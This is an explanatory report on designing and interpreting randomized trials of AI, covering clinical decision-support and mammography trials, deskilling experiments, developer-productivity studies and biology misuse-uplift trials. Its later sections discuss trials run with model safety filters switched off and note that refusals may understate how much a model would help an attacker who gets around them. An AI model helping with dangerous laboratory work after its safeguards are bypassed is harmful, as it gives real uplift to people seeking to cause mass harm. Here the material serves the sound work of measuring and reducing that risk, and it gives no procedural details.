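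Randomizing clinics or clinicians avoids mistaking changes over time for effects of the AI, but it reduces the amount of independent information. Agweyu and colleagues analysed 9,347 patients, about 91 for each clinical officer. If outcomes among patients of the same officer had a correlation of 0.01, the sample would provide as much information as about 4,900 independent patients. If the researchers had randomized the 16 clinics instead, the same correlation within clinics would have reduced that number to about 1,400.

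Randomizing patients gives the most information, but it doesn't work for every AI. A clinician who receives AI advice about one patient can't forget it when treating the next, so Agweyu and colleagues randomized officers instead. Randomizing patients works better in breast screening, because a hospital can assign each mammogram separately to a reading process.

### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 to have their mammograms read in one of two ways. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, an AI assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the main results.

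| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 (95% interval 1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. If the AI and the radiologist both miss a tumour, the programme records a normal result, and researchers learn of the mistake only if the woman later develops symptoms or has another examination.

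A reader study can include old interval cancers, as the 2003 CAD study did, and test whether the software would have caught them. But radiologists missed those cancers without the software, so the study can't show which cancers they will miss once they depend on it. The interval cancer rate on its own overstates misses, because some interval cancers are fast-growing tumours that were not visible at screening. In a randomized trial, such tumours should be about equally common in both groups, so a difference in the rate between groups would point to the reading process.

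Gommers and colleagues set a non-inferiority margin of 20%. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end was below 1.20, so the AI met the margin. The result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. An 18% increase would mean about 3 extra interval cancers per 10,000 women.

The trial ruled out a 20% increase in the rate of interval cancers partly because the AI group happened to have a lower rate. Only about 175 interval cancers occurred in total. If the AI had made no difference, a trial with that many would have ruled out a 20% increase only about one time in five.

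The AI also reduced the radiologists' workload. Earlier results from the trial showed about 44% fewer readings, as one would expect if nearly nine in ten mammograms went to a single reader. A screening programme short of radiologists would therefore benefit even if the AI found no extra cancers, which makes non-inferiority a useful result.

The rise in sensitivity may overstate the benefit of AI. Sensitivity here is the share of cancers found at screening, out of a total that also includes interval cancers, which are found afterwards. The published rates imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening with AI and 262 without it, and that there were about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. The AI group therefore had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers.

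If all 76 extra cancers would otherwise have surfaced within two years, the AI group should have had far fewer interval cancers. Some were probably slower tumours or tumours that would never have caused trouble. Finding the first kind early could save lives, but treating the second kind would be a harm. Sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for the earliest, non-invasive kind, which makes it more plausible that the AI helped to find dangerous tumours early. The next screening rounds should help to separate these explanations, because early detection would leave fewer cancers for later rounds to find.

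MASAI tested a whole process, so it can't show how much of the result came from the AI choosing the number of readers and how much from it helping them detect cancers. Because MASAI compared the AI with two readers, a US clinic where one radiologist reads each mammogram would need a different trial. Results on interval cancers also can't establish how many lives the AI saves. Still, MASAI was a randomized comparison in practice with follow-up long enough to count missed cancers, evidence that CAD lacked when it spread through US clinics.

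### Language models in clinics

Penda's AI Consult uses GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes as they write them. A green mark means no concern, a yellow one offers optional advice, and a red alert interrupts the clinician. From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues then compared visits with and without the tool, nearly 40,000 in all. Independent doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, reviewed the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

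In the main part of the study, after a month's introduction, clinicians with AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Judging from the published figures, reviewers found treatment errors in about 49% of visits with AI and 57% without it. But when Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients did not respond. Most primary care patients recover whatever their treatment plan, so the fall in errors doesn't necessarily mean an equal fall in harm.

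Patients' reports can also be misleading. Of the patients who received inappropriate medicines, 7.9% sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Some may have wanted an antibiotic and been content to get it. Counting visits to other clinics as a sign of bad care would therefore have made needless prescribing look like better care.

The larger concern is that the reviewers saw only the notes. A clinician who examined a child's chest but did not record it could appear to have made an error, and the AI might correct the note without changing the care. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters with AI and 490 without it. Another concern is that OpenAI made the model, funded the study, selected the reviewers and helped analyse the results, although the reviewers knew nothing about the AI or the study's purpose.

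*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this concern at two clinics in Nigeria. Community health workers examined each patient, wrote a plan and then revised it after reading a language model's comments. A doctor on site examined the same patient independently, provided the treatment and later rated both plans without knowing which was which. Other doctors rated some of the plans from written notes alone.

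The doctors who read only the notes preferred the AI-assisted plans, but those who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. The AI led health workers to drop some malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add unnecessary tests for urinary infections and anaemia. The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the AI's comments were helpful. They followed about a third of its recommendations, but were only slightly better than chance at choosing those that brought their plans closer to the doctor's.

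This is strong evidence that reviews of written notes can make an AI look better than it is. It is weaker evidence about AI Consult, because the Nigerian health workers had less training than Kenya's clinical officers and nobody was treated according to their plans. The on-site doctors could also have been wrong, though the laboratory tests support the same conclusion.

Agweyu and colleagues' 2026 trial of AI Consult used treatment failure as its main outcome, so that measure did not depend on notes. The result was not statistically significant. Failure was slightly more common with AI before adjustment, but the adjusted odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, probably because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the comparison group, while Pipeline had 90 and 585.

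Suppose that treatment failed for 4% of patients without AI at Zimmerman and 1% at Pipeline, and that the AI cut both rates by a quarter. Across the two clinics, treatment would fail for 2.8% of AI patients and 2.2% of the others, because a larger share of the AI patients were at Zimmerman. The AI would look harmful even though it helped at both clinics. Adjusting for the clinic corrects this. But when the adjustment reverses the conclusion, readers should want to know that the researchers chose the method before seeing the data.

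Missing patients matter more when outcomes are rare. The researchers lost touch with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other group. That was about 1% or less of each group, but there were only 196 treatment failures in the whole trial. If many of the 32 extra missing patients had become seriously ill, the AI's apparent advantage could have disappeared.

The results of the two Penda studies may differ partly because the clinics did more to encourage clinicians to use the AI in the 2025 study. During that study, Penda tracked how often clinicians left a red alert unresolved, told them how they ranked and sent colleagues to coach them. The share of AI-group visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. The 2026 trial added no such incentives. A hospital that installs the same software without the coaching may not get the results of the 2025 study.

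Fourteen days may also be too short. Njeri, a clinician at Penda, told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had prompted her to refer a child who would otherwise "have just gone home" and who may need surgery. A two-week count of treatment failures could easily miss both the benefit to that child and the harm to another child whom a clinician sent home because the AI raised no alert.

### The cost of rare harms

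For a trial with 80% power and the usual 5% two-sided test, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates of harm without and with the AI. If the rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the bracket is 0.0099 + 0.0196 = 0.0295 and the squared difference is 0.0001, which gives about 2,300 people per group.

| Rate of harm without AI | People per group to detect a doubling | People per group to detect a 20% increase |
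|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 200 | 3,800 |
| 1 in 100 | 2,300 | 43,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 23,500 | 430,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 235,000 | 4.3 million |

When a harm is ten times rarer, a trial needs roughly ten times as many people to detect the same relative increase, but the number of harmful events it needs stays nearly constant. To detect a doubling in the rate of harm, researchers need about 70 events across both groups, whether these come from 4,600 people or 470,000. Detecting a 20% increase takes more than 900 events. Agweyu and colleagues had only 31 deaths or hospitalizations to compare, so they had little chance of detecting even a doubling. These figures assume that patients' outcomes are independent, so a trial that randomizes clinicians or clinics needs more people.

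Researchers can reduce the number of patients they need by studying people at higher risk. They can also concentrate on cases where the AI could have changed something, running it silently in the comparison group to identify the same kind of case. Suppose the AI raises an alert in 20% of visits. Without AI, harm follows 4% of those visits and 0.25% of the rest, or 1% overall. If the AI halves the harm in visits with an alert, the overall rate falls to 0.6%. Detecting the effect takes about 7,800 patients per group if the study compares all visits, but about 1,100 if it compares only visits with an alert.

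This shortcut leaves out patients who were harmed because the AI failed to flag a problem, such as a dangerous prescription. Clinicians who see alerts may also learn to avoid triggering them, which makes their remaining alert visits less comparable with those of clinicians who don't see alerts. In Korom and colleagues' study, the share of visits in which the AI's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, but stayed at 45% to 50% among those who could not. The visits that still began with a red alert in the first group may have been the harder ones, which would make the AI look worse.

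A clinic can also investigate harmful events one at a time. Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the 2025 study, and reviewers found none in which the AI's advice had created a new risk. In three reports from the AI group, including one about a pregnant woman who received an unsuitable medicine, the AI had failed to suggest a safer alternative. Such reviews show how harm happens, but they can't be used to calculate a harm rate, because staff don't report every event and may be less likely to notice harm when the AI has approved the decision.

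### Loss of skill

Some harms may take months to appear. A doctor who relies on AI may gradually get worse at working without it, which researchers call *deskilling*. The best-known medical evidence is a 2025 colonoscopy study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. Four Polish centres had introduced an AI that points out growths in the bowel, but doctors still performed some colonoscopies without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28% of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22% of those examined without it afterwards.

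A fall of 6 points could mean more missed growths and eventually more cancers. But this was a before-and-after comparison, and the patients, the workload or the choice of which colonoscopies to do without AI could have changed too. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) class the study with the largely correlational evidence on deskilling. Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may have kept their skill but searched less carefully once they were used to having help. Retraining would address a loss of skill but might not make doctors search more carefully.

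Randomized evidence comes mainly from education. Liu and colleagues cite a trial in which high school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, although the effect was smaller with a version designed to tutor them. Another trial found lasting losses among undergraduates who had used AI for coursework. Liu and colleagues ran three experiments of their own, with 1,222 people recruited online, to test whether a few minutes of help could have a similar effect. Participants worked through a series of problems with or without GPT-5, then all answered three more without it.

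| Experiment | Correct after using AI | Correct without ever using AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment overstates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but people with AI could pass by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 26% of the comparison group but only 3% of the AI group, so the comparison group lost many more of its weakest members. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a test given before the practice problems, and each group lost about 12%. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant, though it was significant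 in the reading experiment.

These results are evidence of a small short-term loss, but not yet of deskilling. People who solved the practice problems themselves had more practice, so part of the gap may be learning that the AI users missed rather than ability they lost. Participants also received the same pay whether they were right or wrong, and they lost access to the AI without warning, so some may have seen no reason to try or been annoyed. Liu and colleagues tested participants within minutes, so it is unclear whether the effect would fade by the next day or build up over months of use.

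How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, those who said they mainly asked for answers got 65% of the final problems right, compared with 76% of those who asked for hints. The two groups had scored about the same on the first test, but participants chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for answers may have been less motivated to begin with. A trial could test this by randomly assigning some participants an AI that gives only hints.

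AI might also improve people's skills. Korom and colleagues think red first responses fell because clinicians were learning to avoid common mistakes. The comparison with clinicians who couldn't see the alerts makes a general trend an unlikely explanation. However, the AI was judging the notes, so clinicians may have learned to write notes that it would rate well, and nobody tested them with the AI switched off.

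A convincing study of deskilling would test clinicians without AI, randomly assign half of them to use it for several months, and then test everyone again without it. The comparison group matters most in studies of trainees, because a trainee who never acquires a skill will show no decline from the first test.

Losing skill can raise the error rate even while the AI is working, because people also need their skill to catch its mistakes. The pharmacists in the earlier example missed 20% of the AI's errors. If a few years of reliance raised that share to 60%, their overall error rate would rise from 1.95% to 3.95% with the same AI. A two-week trial at the start would have measured only the lower rate.

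## Adapting the designs to general-purpose AI models

A chatbot study can borrow most of its design from radiology, with users in place of readers and tasks in place of cases. Researchers need enough of both for the results to apply to other people and tasks. Software that marks scans gives every reader the same marks on the same image, but a chatbot's answer depends on how the user words the question and can change even when the wording stays the same.

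### Users, tasks and conversations

Conversations therefore add a source of variation. In the UK trial described earlier, two users reported almost the same symptoms to the same model and got opposite advice. This chance variation averages out over many conversations, but a consistent mistake doesn't. If a chatbot gets a drug dose wrong however people ask, everyone who does that task will see the wrong dose, just as every reader of a scan works without a mark that the software failed to make. Only adding more tasks makes the result depend less on such mistakes.

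People also remember tasks better than scans. Radiologists show little sign of recognising a mammogram after a few weeks, but a programmer who has fixed a bug can't fix it again as if it were new. Each user should therefore do a task only once, with AI for half the tasks and without it for the rest. A study with 20 users and 10 tasks could use this layout:

| | Tasks 1–5 | Tasks 6–10 |
|---|---|---|
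| Users 1–10 | With AI | Without AI |
| Users 11–20 | Without AI | With AI |

A skilled user raises the average scores with and without AI by the same amount, as does an easy task, so neither distorts the comparison. Three other sources of variation still affect it.

| Source of variation | Example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Some users gain more from AI than others | One user checks the chatbot's sums and another copies them | More users |
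| AI helps more with some tasks than with others | The chatbot explains a contract well but misreads a bus timetable | More tasks |
| The same user could do better or worse at the same task | The user happens to mention the detail that matters | More sessions |

If every user does equally many tasks, half of them with AI, and half the attempts at each task are with AI, then

variance of the average effect = σ²(user gains)/users + σ²(task gains)/tasks + 4σ²(session)/sessions

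This formula is similar to the one for reader studies, but simpler. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100 and the standard deviations are 10 points for user gains, 15 for task gains and 25 for sessions.

| Design | Sessions | Tasks per user | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 users, 10 tasks | 200 | 10 | 6.3 points |
| 40 users, 10 tasks | 400 | 10 | 5.6 points |
| 20 users, 20 tasks | 400 | 20 | 4.7 points |
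| 40 users, each doing 10 of 20 tasks | 400 | 10 | 4.5 points |

Doubling the number of tasks helps more here than doubling the number of users, because the benefit of AI varies more between tasks than between people. Researchers often add users instead, since recruiting another hundred people online is easier than writing ten more good tasks.

The session variance combines the chatbot's randomness with the user's. To separate them, researchers can send each user's first message to the model again, say 20 times, and score the replies. The model is inconsistent if the scores vary widely for a single message, and the users' wording matters more if the scores vary mainly between different users' messages. This works only for first messages, because later ones respond to what the chatbot has already said.

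### Sampling tasks without a list of uses

A hospital can study every eligible patient in order, but nobody has a complete list of what people do with a chatbot. The result can therefore depend on which tasks the researchers choose. Suppose bug fixes and design tasks normally take equally long, and AI shortens bug fixes by 40% but lengthens design tasks by 10%. If 80% of the tasks in a study are bug fixes and the rest are design tasks, AI will save 30% of the total time. If 20% are bug fixes, it will save none.

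Researchers can sample tasks from records of chatbot use, ask experts to write them, or have participants bring their own work. Records show what people do now, but not the uses they have yet to discover. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the interview study described earlier, reports a proposal for several organisations to build shared task libraries. These would make studies cheaper and easier to compare, though a shared library can still be unrepresentative, and developers may start training models on it.

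Gaps in the list matter most in misuse research. One of the experts interviewed warned that finding no uplift on one route to an attack doesn't rule out uplift on routes that nobody studied.

### Randomizing tasks within each person

The layout above gives every user some tasks with AI and some without. Researchers could instead give each user AI for every task or for none, as Bean and colleagues did, but differences in users' general skill would then no longer cancel out. If half of the 20 users had AI throughout and skill varied with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error would rise from 6.3 to 11.2 points, and the researchers would need about 117 users to return it to 6.3.

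The best-known example of randomizing tasks within each person is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The researchers recruited 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real bugs and features they planned to work on, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and the researchers used the forecasts to adjust for difficulty.

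Developers had to define each task before the coin flip. Otherwise, those with AI might have looked more productive by a count of finished tasks or lines of code only because they split their work into smaller pieces or wrote longer code. The developers also recorded their screens so the researchers could check whether they followed the rules.

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved 20%. This gap between belief and measurement is a strong reason not to rely on surveys that ask people whether AI helps them. The slowdown itself is weak evidence about AI today, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are many generations old, and worked on large projects they already knew well.

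An earlier trial at Google used the more usual design, with a single task. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, timed 96 engineers on a complex task and estimated that AI made them about 21% faster, with a wide interval. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the tools, people and tasks differed. But a study with one task can't show how much its result depends on that task, however many people take part.

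Randomizing within each person has two drawbacks. A developer who learns a trick from AI on Monday can use it without AI on Tuesday, which makes the two conditions more alike. The design also can't measure slow effects such as loss of skill, because everyone keeps switching between working with AI and working without it.

### When people refuse to work without AI

In August 2025 METR began a larger trial with newer tools, but the design started to fail. METR (2026) reports data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Among the ten developers who had taken part before, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among the 47 new recruits, tasks took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved.

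More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held some tasks back. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 by hand. Suppose 100 tasks each take two hours without AI, and AI halves the time for 40 of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 20% of the total time. If the developers hold back 30 of the 40 tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving will be only 7%.

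If developers hold back tasks before the coin flip, the result covers a narrower range of work, but the comparison is still fair for the tasks they submit. Abandoning tasks after the coin flip is a worse problem because it can bias the comparison. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they abandoned the hardest ones, the remaining tasks without AI would be unusually easy, and AI would look less useful than it was.

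Some developers also found it hard to record their time, because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the refusals, but the pay cut probably contributed, and the trial can't show how much each mattered.

METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, which might persuade more people to follow the rules. It could also set the tasks itself so that developers couldn't hold any back, but the trial would be less realistic than one that uses their own work. Randomizing developers instead of tasks would give them less reason to hold tasks back, but even more people would refuse to take part if they might have to give up AI completely.

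Some people refuse to work without AI, but researchers can still include them by comparing a new AI tool with the one they already use. Companies often release products in stages, which an expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called an underused opportunity for experiments. Comparing two tools can't show what AI as a whole has changed, but once most people won't work without AI, a health service or an employer seldom needs to know how they would manage without it. Researchers studying harm also have another reason to keep these people in the sample, because those who depend on AI most will also meet its errors most often.

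### Five people and twenty papers

A study can get a clear result from very few people if each does many tasks and the effect is large. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial based on the kind of work in CORE-Bench, a test of whether AI agents can rerun the code behind published research. Five people with master's degrees in data science tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers. Each person attempted ten papers, five with an agent running GPT-5.4 and five without, for a total of 50 sessions. Two or three people attempted each paper, at least one with the agent and at least one without.

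Sessions without the agent took 2.11 times as long as sessions with it. The published standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 1.6 to 2.7. The true ratio may well be higher, because 5 of the 25 sessions without the agent reached the three-hour limit and none of the sessions with the agent did.

The five participants were co-authors of the study, so they knew what it was testing and may have worked differently without meaning to. A larger problem for studying harm is that the trial measured time but not whether the answers were right. In 19 of the 25 agent sessions, a person started the agent and it then did all the work. When an agent works alone, the person's main job is to notice its mistakes. To measure how well people do that, researchers need tasks with known answers, including some that the agent gets wrong.

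### Keeping the comparison fair

The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed in interviews ranged from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. If a trial of median size gives each person one task and about half succeed, its margin of error is about 19 percentage points. The interviewees described several other problems that adding participants would not solve.

**Models that change during the study.** A researcher planning a cybersecurity trial noticed that a public model had begun to refuse more requests, although its name had not changed. If an update reaches everyone at once, the comparison with people working without AI can remain fair, but the result describes a mixture of two systems. If it reaches only some participants, they are no longer all using the same system. Researchers usually ask the developer for a fixed version of the model, so they depend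 on its cooperation. They also have to keep the software around the model unchanged. Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's accuracy on their benchmark was about 40% higher with one version of OpenAI's coding program than with a later one. A fixed version may also be out of date by the time the results appear.

**Contamination.** Participants in a drug trial can rarely get the drug on their own, but anyone in a comparison group can open a chatbot. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 30% to 50%, and a quarter of the comparison group secretly use it. That group will score 35%, making the measured effect 15 points instead of 20. Researchers can lend participants laptops that block AI sites, keep logs, or promise not to punish anyone who admits to using AI. None of these measures will catch everyone who uses AI on a phone, and bonuses for good results make cheating more tempting.

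Removing the people who cheated can make the estimate less accurate, because if struggling participants were the most likely to cheat, the remaining comparison group will be unusually able. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* instead recommends keeping everyone in their assigned group for the main analysis, then estimating the effect of actual AI use as a check. In the example, AI use differed by 75 percentage points between the groups, so the estimate is 15 ÷ 0.75, or 20 points. This is correct only if group assignment affects people's results solely through their use of AI.

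**Unequal skill with AI.** One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice might gain little from AI but succeed at the same task after six months of practice. Training participants to use AI reduces these differences. However, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that the training may also teach participants something about the task, which can bias the results if only the AI group receives it. They suggest training both groups. Whether to train people depends on the study's question. Attackers may practise for months, so a misuse trial without training could underestimate the danger. A trial of a public health chatbot should give users only the instructions they would normally get, or it will overestimate how well they do.

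Researchers can't hide a chatbot from the person using it, so participants know which group they are in. Those who have the chatbot may try harder because they expect to do well, or put in less effort because they expect it to do the work. Researchers can hide the groups from the people who score the answers, and give both groups the same interface with the AI features switched off for one, but participants will still have their own expectations. People also know when they are using AI in practice, so a study of real use should count the effect of expectations as part of the result. Expectations are a bias only when researchers want to measure what the model itself contributes, and comparing two models under the same name avoids most of that bias. High expectations also don't guarantee good results, as METR's first trial showed.

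**Changing baselines.** Search engines now show AI summaries, so participants limited to the internet can still get help from AI. Nadgir and colleagues' participants had to switch the summaries off in every Google search. Some misuse trials try to recreate the internet of 2023, but McCaslin and colleagues point out that much of what is online has changed since then, including the amount of text written by AI. The experts in the interview study want shared conventions for what a comparison group may use. These would make studies easier to compare, but researchers may still need both a fixed baseline and an up-to-date one, for the reasons given earlier. Including both in one trial requires about 50% more participants.

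### Guidelines for running and reporting trials

Fields such as medicine have long had agreed standards for trials, and AI researchers are now trying to write their own. *Principles and Guidelines*, presented at a workshop in 2026, sets out 33 guidelines. Many are familiar from medicine, including registering the plan in advance, naming one main outcome and reporting harms as well as benefits. Others are specific to AI, such as measuring participants' skill with AI before assigning them to groups and logging how much each person uses it.

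The most demanding guideline is the significance cut-off of 0.005, a tenth of the usual 0.05. For planning, the guidelines suggest assuming that AI changes scores by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. The table shows how many people a trial with two equal groups would need for 80% power.

| Effect to detect | People needed at 0.05 | People needed at 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall effect of 0.4 standard deviations | 200 | 330 |
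| Overall effect of 0.3 standard deviations | 350 | 590 |
| Difference of 0.3 standard deviations between the gains of two equal subgroups | 1,400 | 2,400 |

A misuse trial with 110 people, the median in the interview study, would detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations 55% of the time at the usual cut-off and 24% of the time at the stricter one. The guidelines partly allow for this low detection rate by also recommending that researchers treat the strength of evidence as a matter of degree and report intervals. A developer could therefore treat a result that misses the cut-off as a reason for caution.

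The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines leads to better studies. It also argues against adopting only some of them, because strength in one area can't make up for a gap in another. That is a good reason not to call a trial rigorous just because it met 25 of the 33, but a small team should still follow the ones that take little effort. Recording the model's version, for example, takes a minute, and without it nobody can interpret the result a year later.

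Poor reporting is a problem. One expert complained to Paskov and colleagues that developers often don't report whether participants had a day or a week for the task. McCaslin and colleagues developed STREAM, a standard for reports on chemical and biological risks. It covers tests of AI on its own, but in an appendix they provisionally advise researchers running uplift trials to explain how they chose the task, what they meant by a "novice", how they prevented cheating and what the trial was too small to show.

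It also covers whether the model's safeguards were switched on, which may be the most important detail in a misuse trial. If participants gained nothing because the model kept refusing, the result is weak evidence of how much the model would help an attacker who finds a way around the refusals. Developers may have good reasons to keep some details of a dangerous task secret. McCaslin and colleagues suggest showing these details to an independent body, which can then vouch for them in the published report.

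### Description or statistical power?

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) reach almost the opposite conclusion from the guidelines. They observed ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, attempting a harmless biology procedure with or without ChatGPT. They argue that seeking statistical power "does not make sense for uplift studies" because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They would rather divide the procedure into stages, record every mistake, and describe how AI changes what people do.

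When volunteers tried a version of ChatGPT with video and speech, its instructions often mentioned a red button that the equipment didn't have. This observation is the researchers' best argument, because a pass rate would not have revealed it. It suggests that models could be made safer by refusing detailed help with operating laboratory equipment. The researchers also argue that regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer about uplift.

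But developers do need one when deciding whether to release a model or add a safeguard. Variation between people is also a reason to run larger trials, because in a small one it can easily look like an effect of AI. Three of the five volunteers with ChatGPT finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If ChatGPT made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur about 26% of the time. A small study is even weaker evidence of safety. If none of five people gets dangerous help from a model, the true share who would could still be as high as 45%.

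Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that larger studies are better and offer a rule for choosing the size. If an attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, the group with AI should have about 100 people, so that the study can detect success that occurs in about 1% of attempts. But a group of 100 would have only a 63% chance of including even one such success, and raising that to 95% would take about 300 people. The rule also treats 100 people who each try once as equivalent to one person who tries 100 times, although the persistent person learns from each failure.

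The guidelines have the opposite weakness, in that following them strictly would leave the most realistic trials undone, since few organisations could put 590 novices through several days of laboratory work. Small studies are worth running to find out where people get stuck and whether a task is suitable, provided nobody uses them to estimate the size of the effect or to declare a model safe. Larger trials can collect the same observations through screen recordings and interviews, as the guidelines recommend.

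Researchers who can recruit only a few participants can collect more data from each one. Nadgir and colleagues needed only five people because each did ten tasks. A laboratory trial could similarly randomize the stages of a procedure, giving each person AI for some stages and not for others. Everyone would start each stage with correctly prepared materials, so an early failure wouldn't end the attempt. People would still carry over what they had learned from AI in earlier stages, so the trial would probably underestimate how much AI helps someone who has it throughout.

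## Trials of whether AI helps people do dangerous tasks

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes what was then the largest public misuse trial in a biology laboratory. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience and worked on harmless stand-in tasks.

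### Eight weeks in the laboratory

The participants, mostly undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together simulated making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus they used was harmless. Staff told them what to produce but not how, and let them try each task as often as they liked.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off, and 76 people to use only the internet. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before being assigned, so the course could not favour one group. Four people in the internet-only group later admitted using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change any of the conclusions.

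Participants handed in physical samples under code names. Two couriers collected the samples, and the testing staff received both groups' samples mixed together, so they could not tell which participants had used AI. Testing samples in a laboratory gives much firmer evidence than asking an expert to judge a written plan.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three central tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%). The *risk ratio*, the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting the chance of success by about three-quarters to multiplying it by more than two and a half.

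The interval is so wide because almost everyone failed. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group would succeed, and experts and experienced forecasters surveyed for a companion study predicted 12.0%. The table shows how many people a trial needs to detect a doubling of each success rate, with 80% power and the usual two-sided test.

| Source of the rate | Success without AI | People per group to detect a doubling |
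|---|---|---|
| Researchers' plan | 18.8% | 86 |
| Forecasters | 12.0% | 157 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 317 |

At the actual success rate, the trial would have needed about four times as many people. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Although the AI group did slightly worse, the trial could not rule out a doubling, because the success rate without AI is uncertain. If the true rates were 4% without AI and 8% with it, results like these would not be surprising.

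### Partial progress

The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, which 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group completed. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the internet group completed it, a statistically significant difference. However, this was one of several tests, all of which were one-sided, meaning they looked only for evidence that AI helps. Excluding people who stopped attending can also make the groups less comparable, although similar numbers left each group.

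The researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model to get a more precise estimate. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence. This estimate is for a single average task, so it doesn't replace the result for the whole sequence, and the researchers chose the analysis after they knew how few people had finished. They conclude that an effect larger than 2.6 is unlikely. That should reassure a policymaker who feared a tenfold increase, but it doesn't rule out a doubling, which a developer might have set as its limit.

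Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found the AI group ahead at 21 of them. These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. A statistical model that accounts for this put the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. Recording steps is still useful when few people finish, because a count of completions treats someone who gets halfway in eight weeks, and might finish in sixteen, the same as someone who never started.

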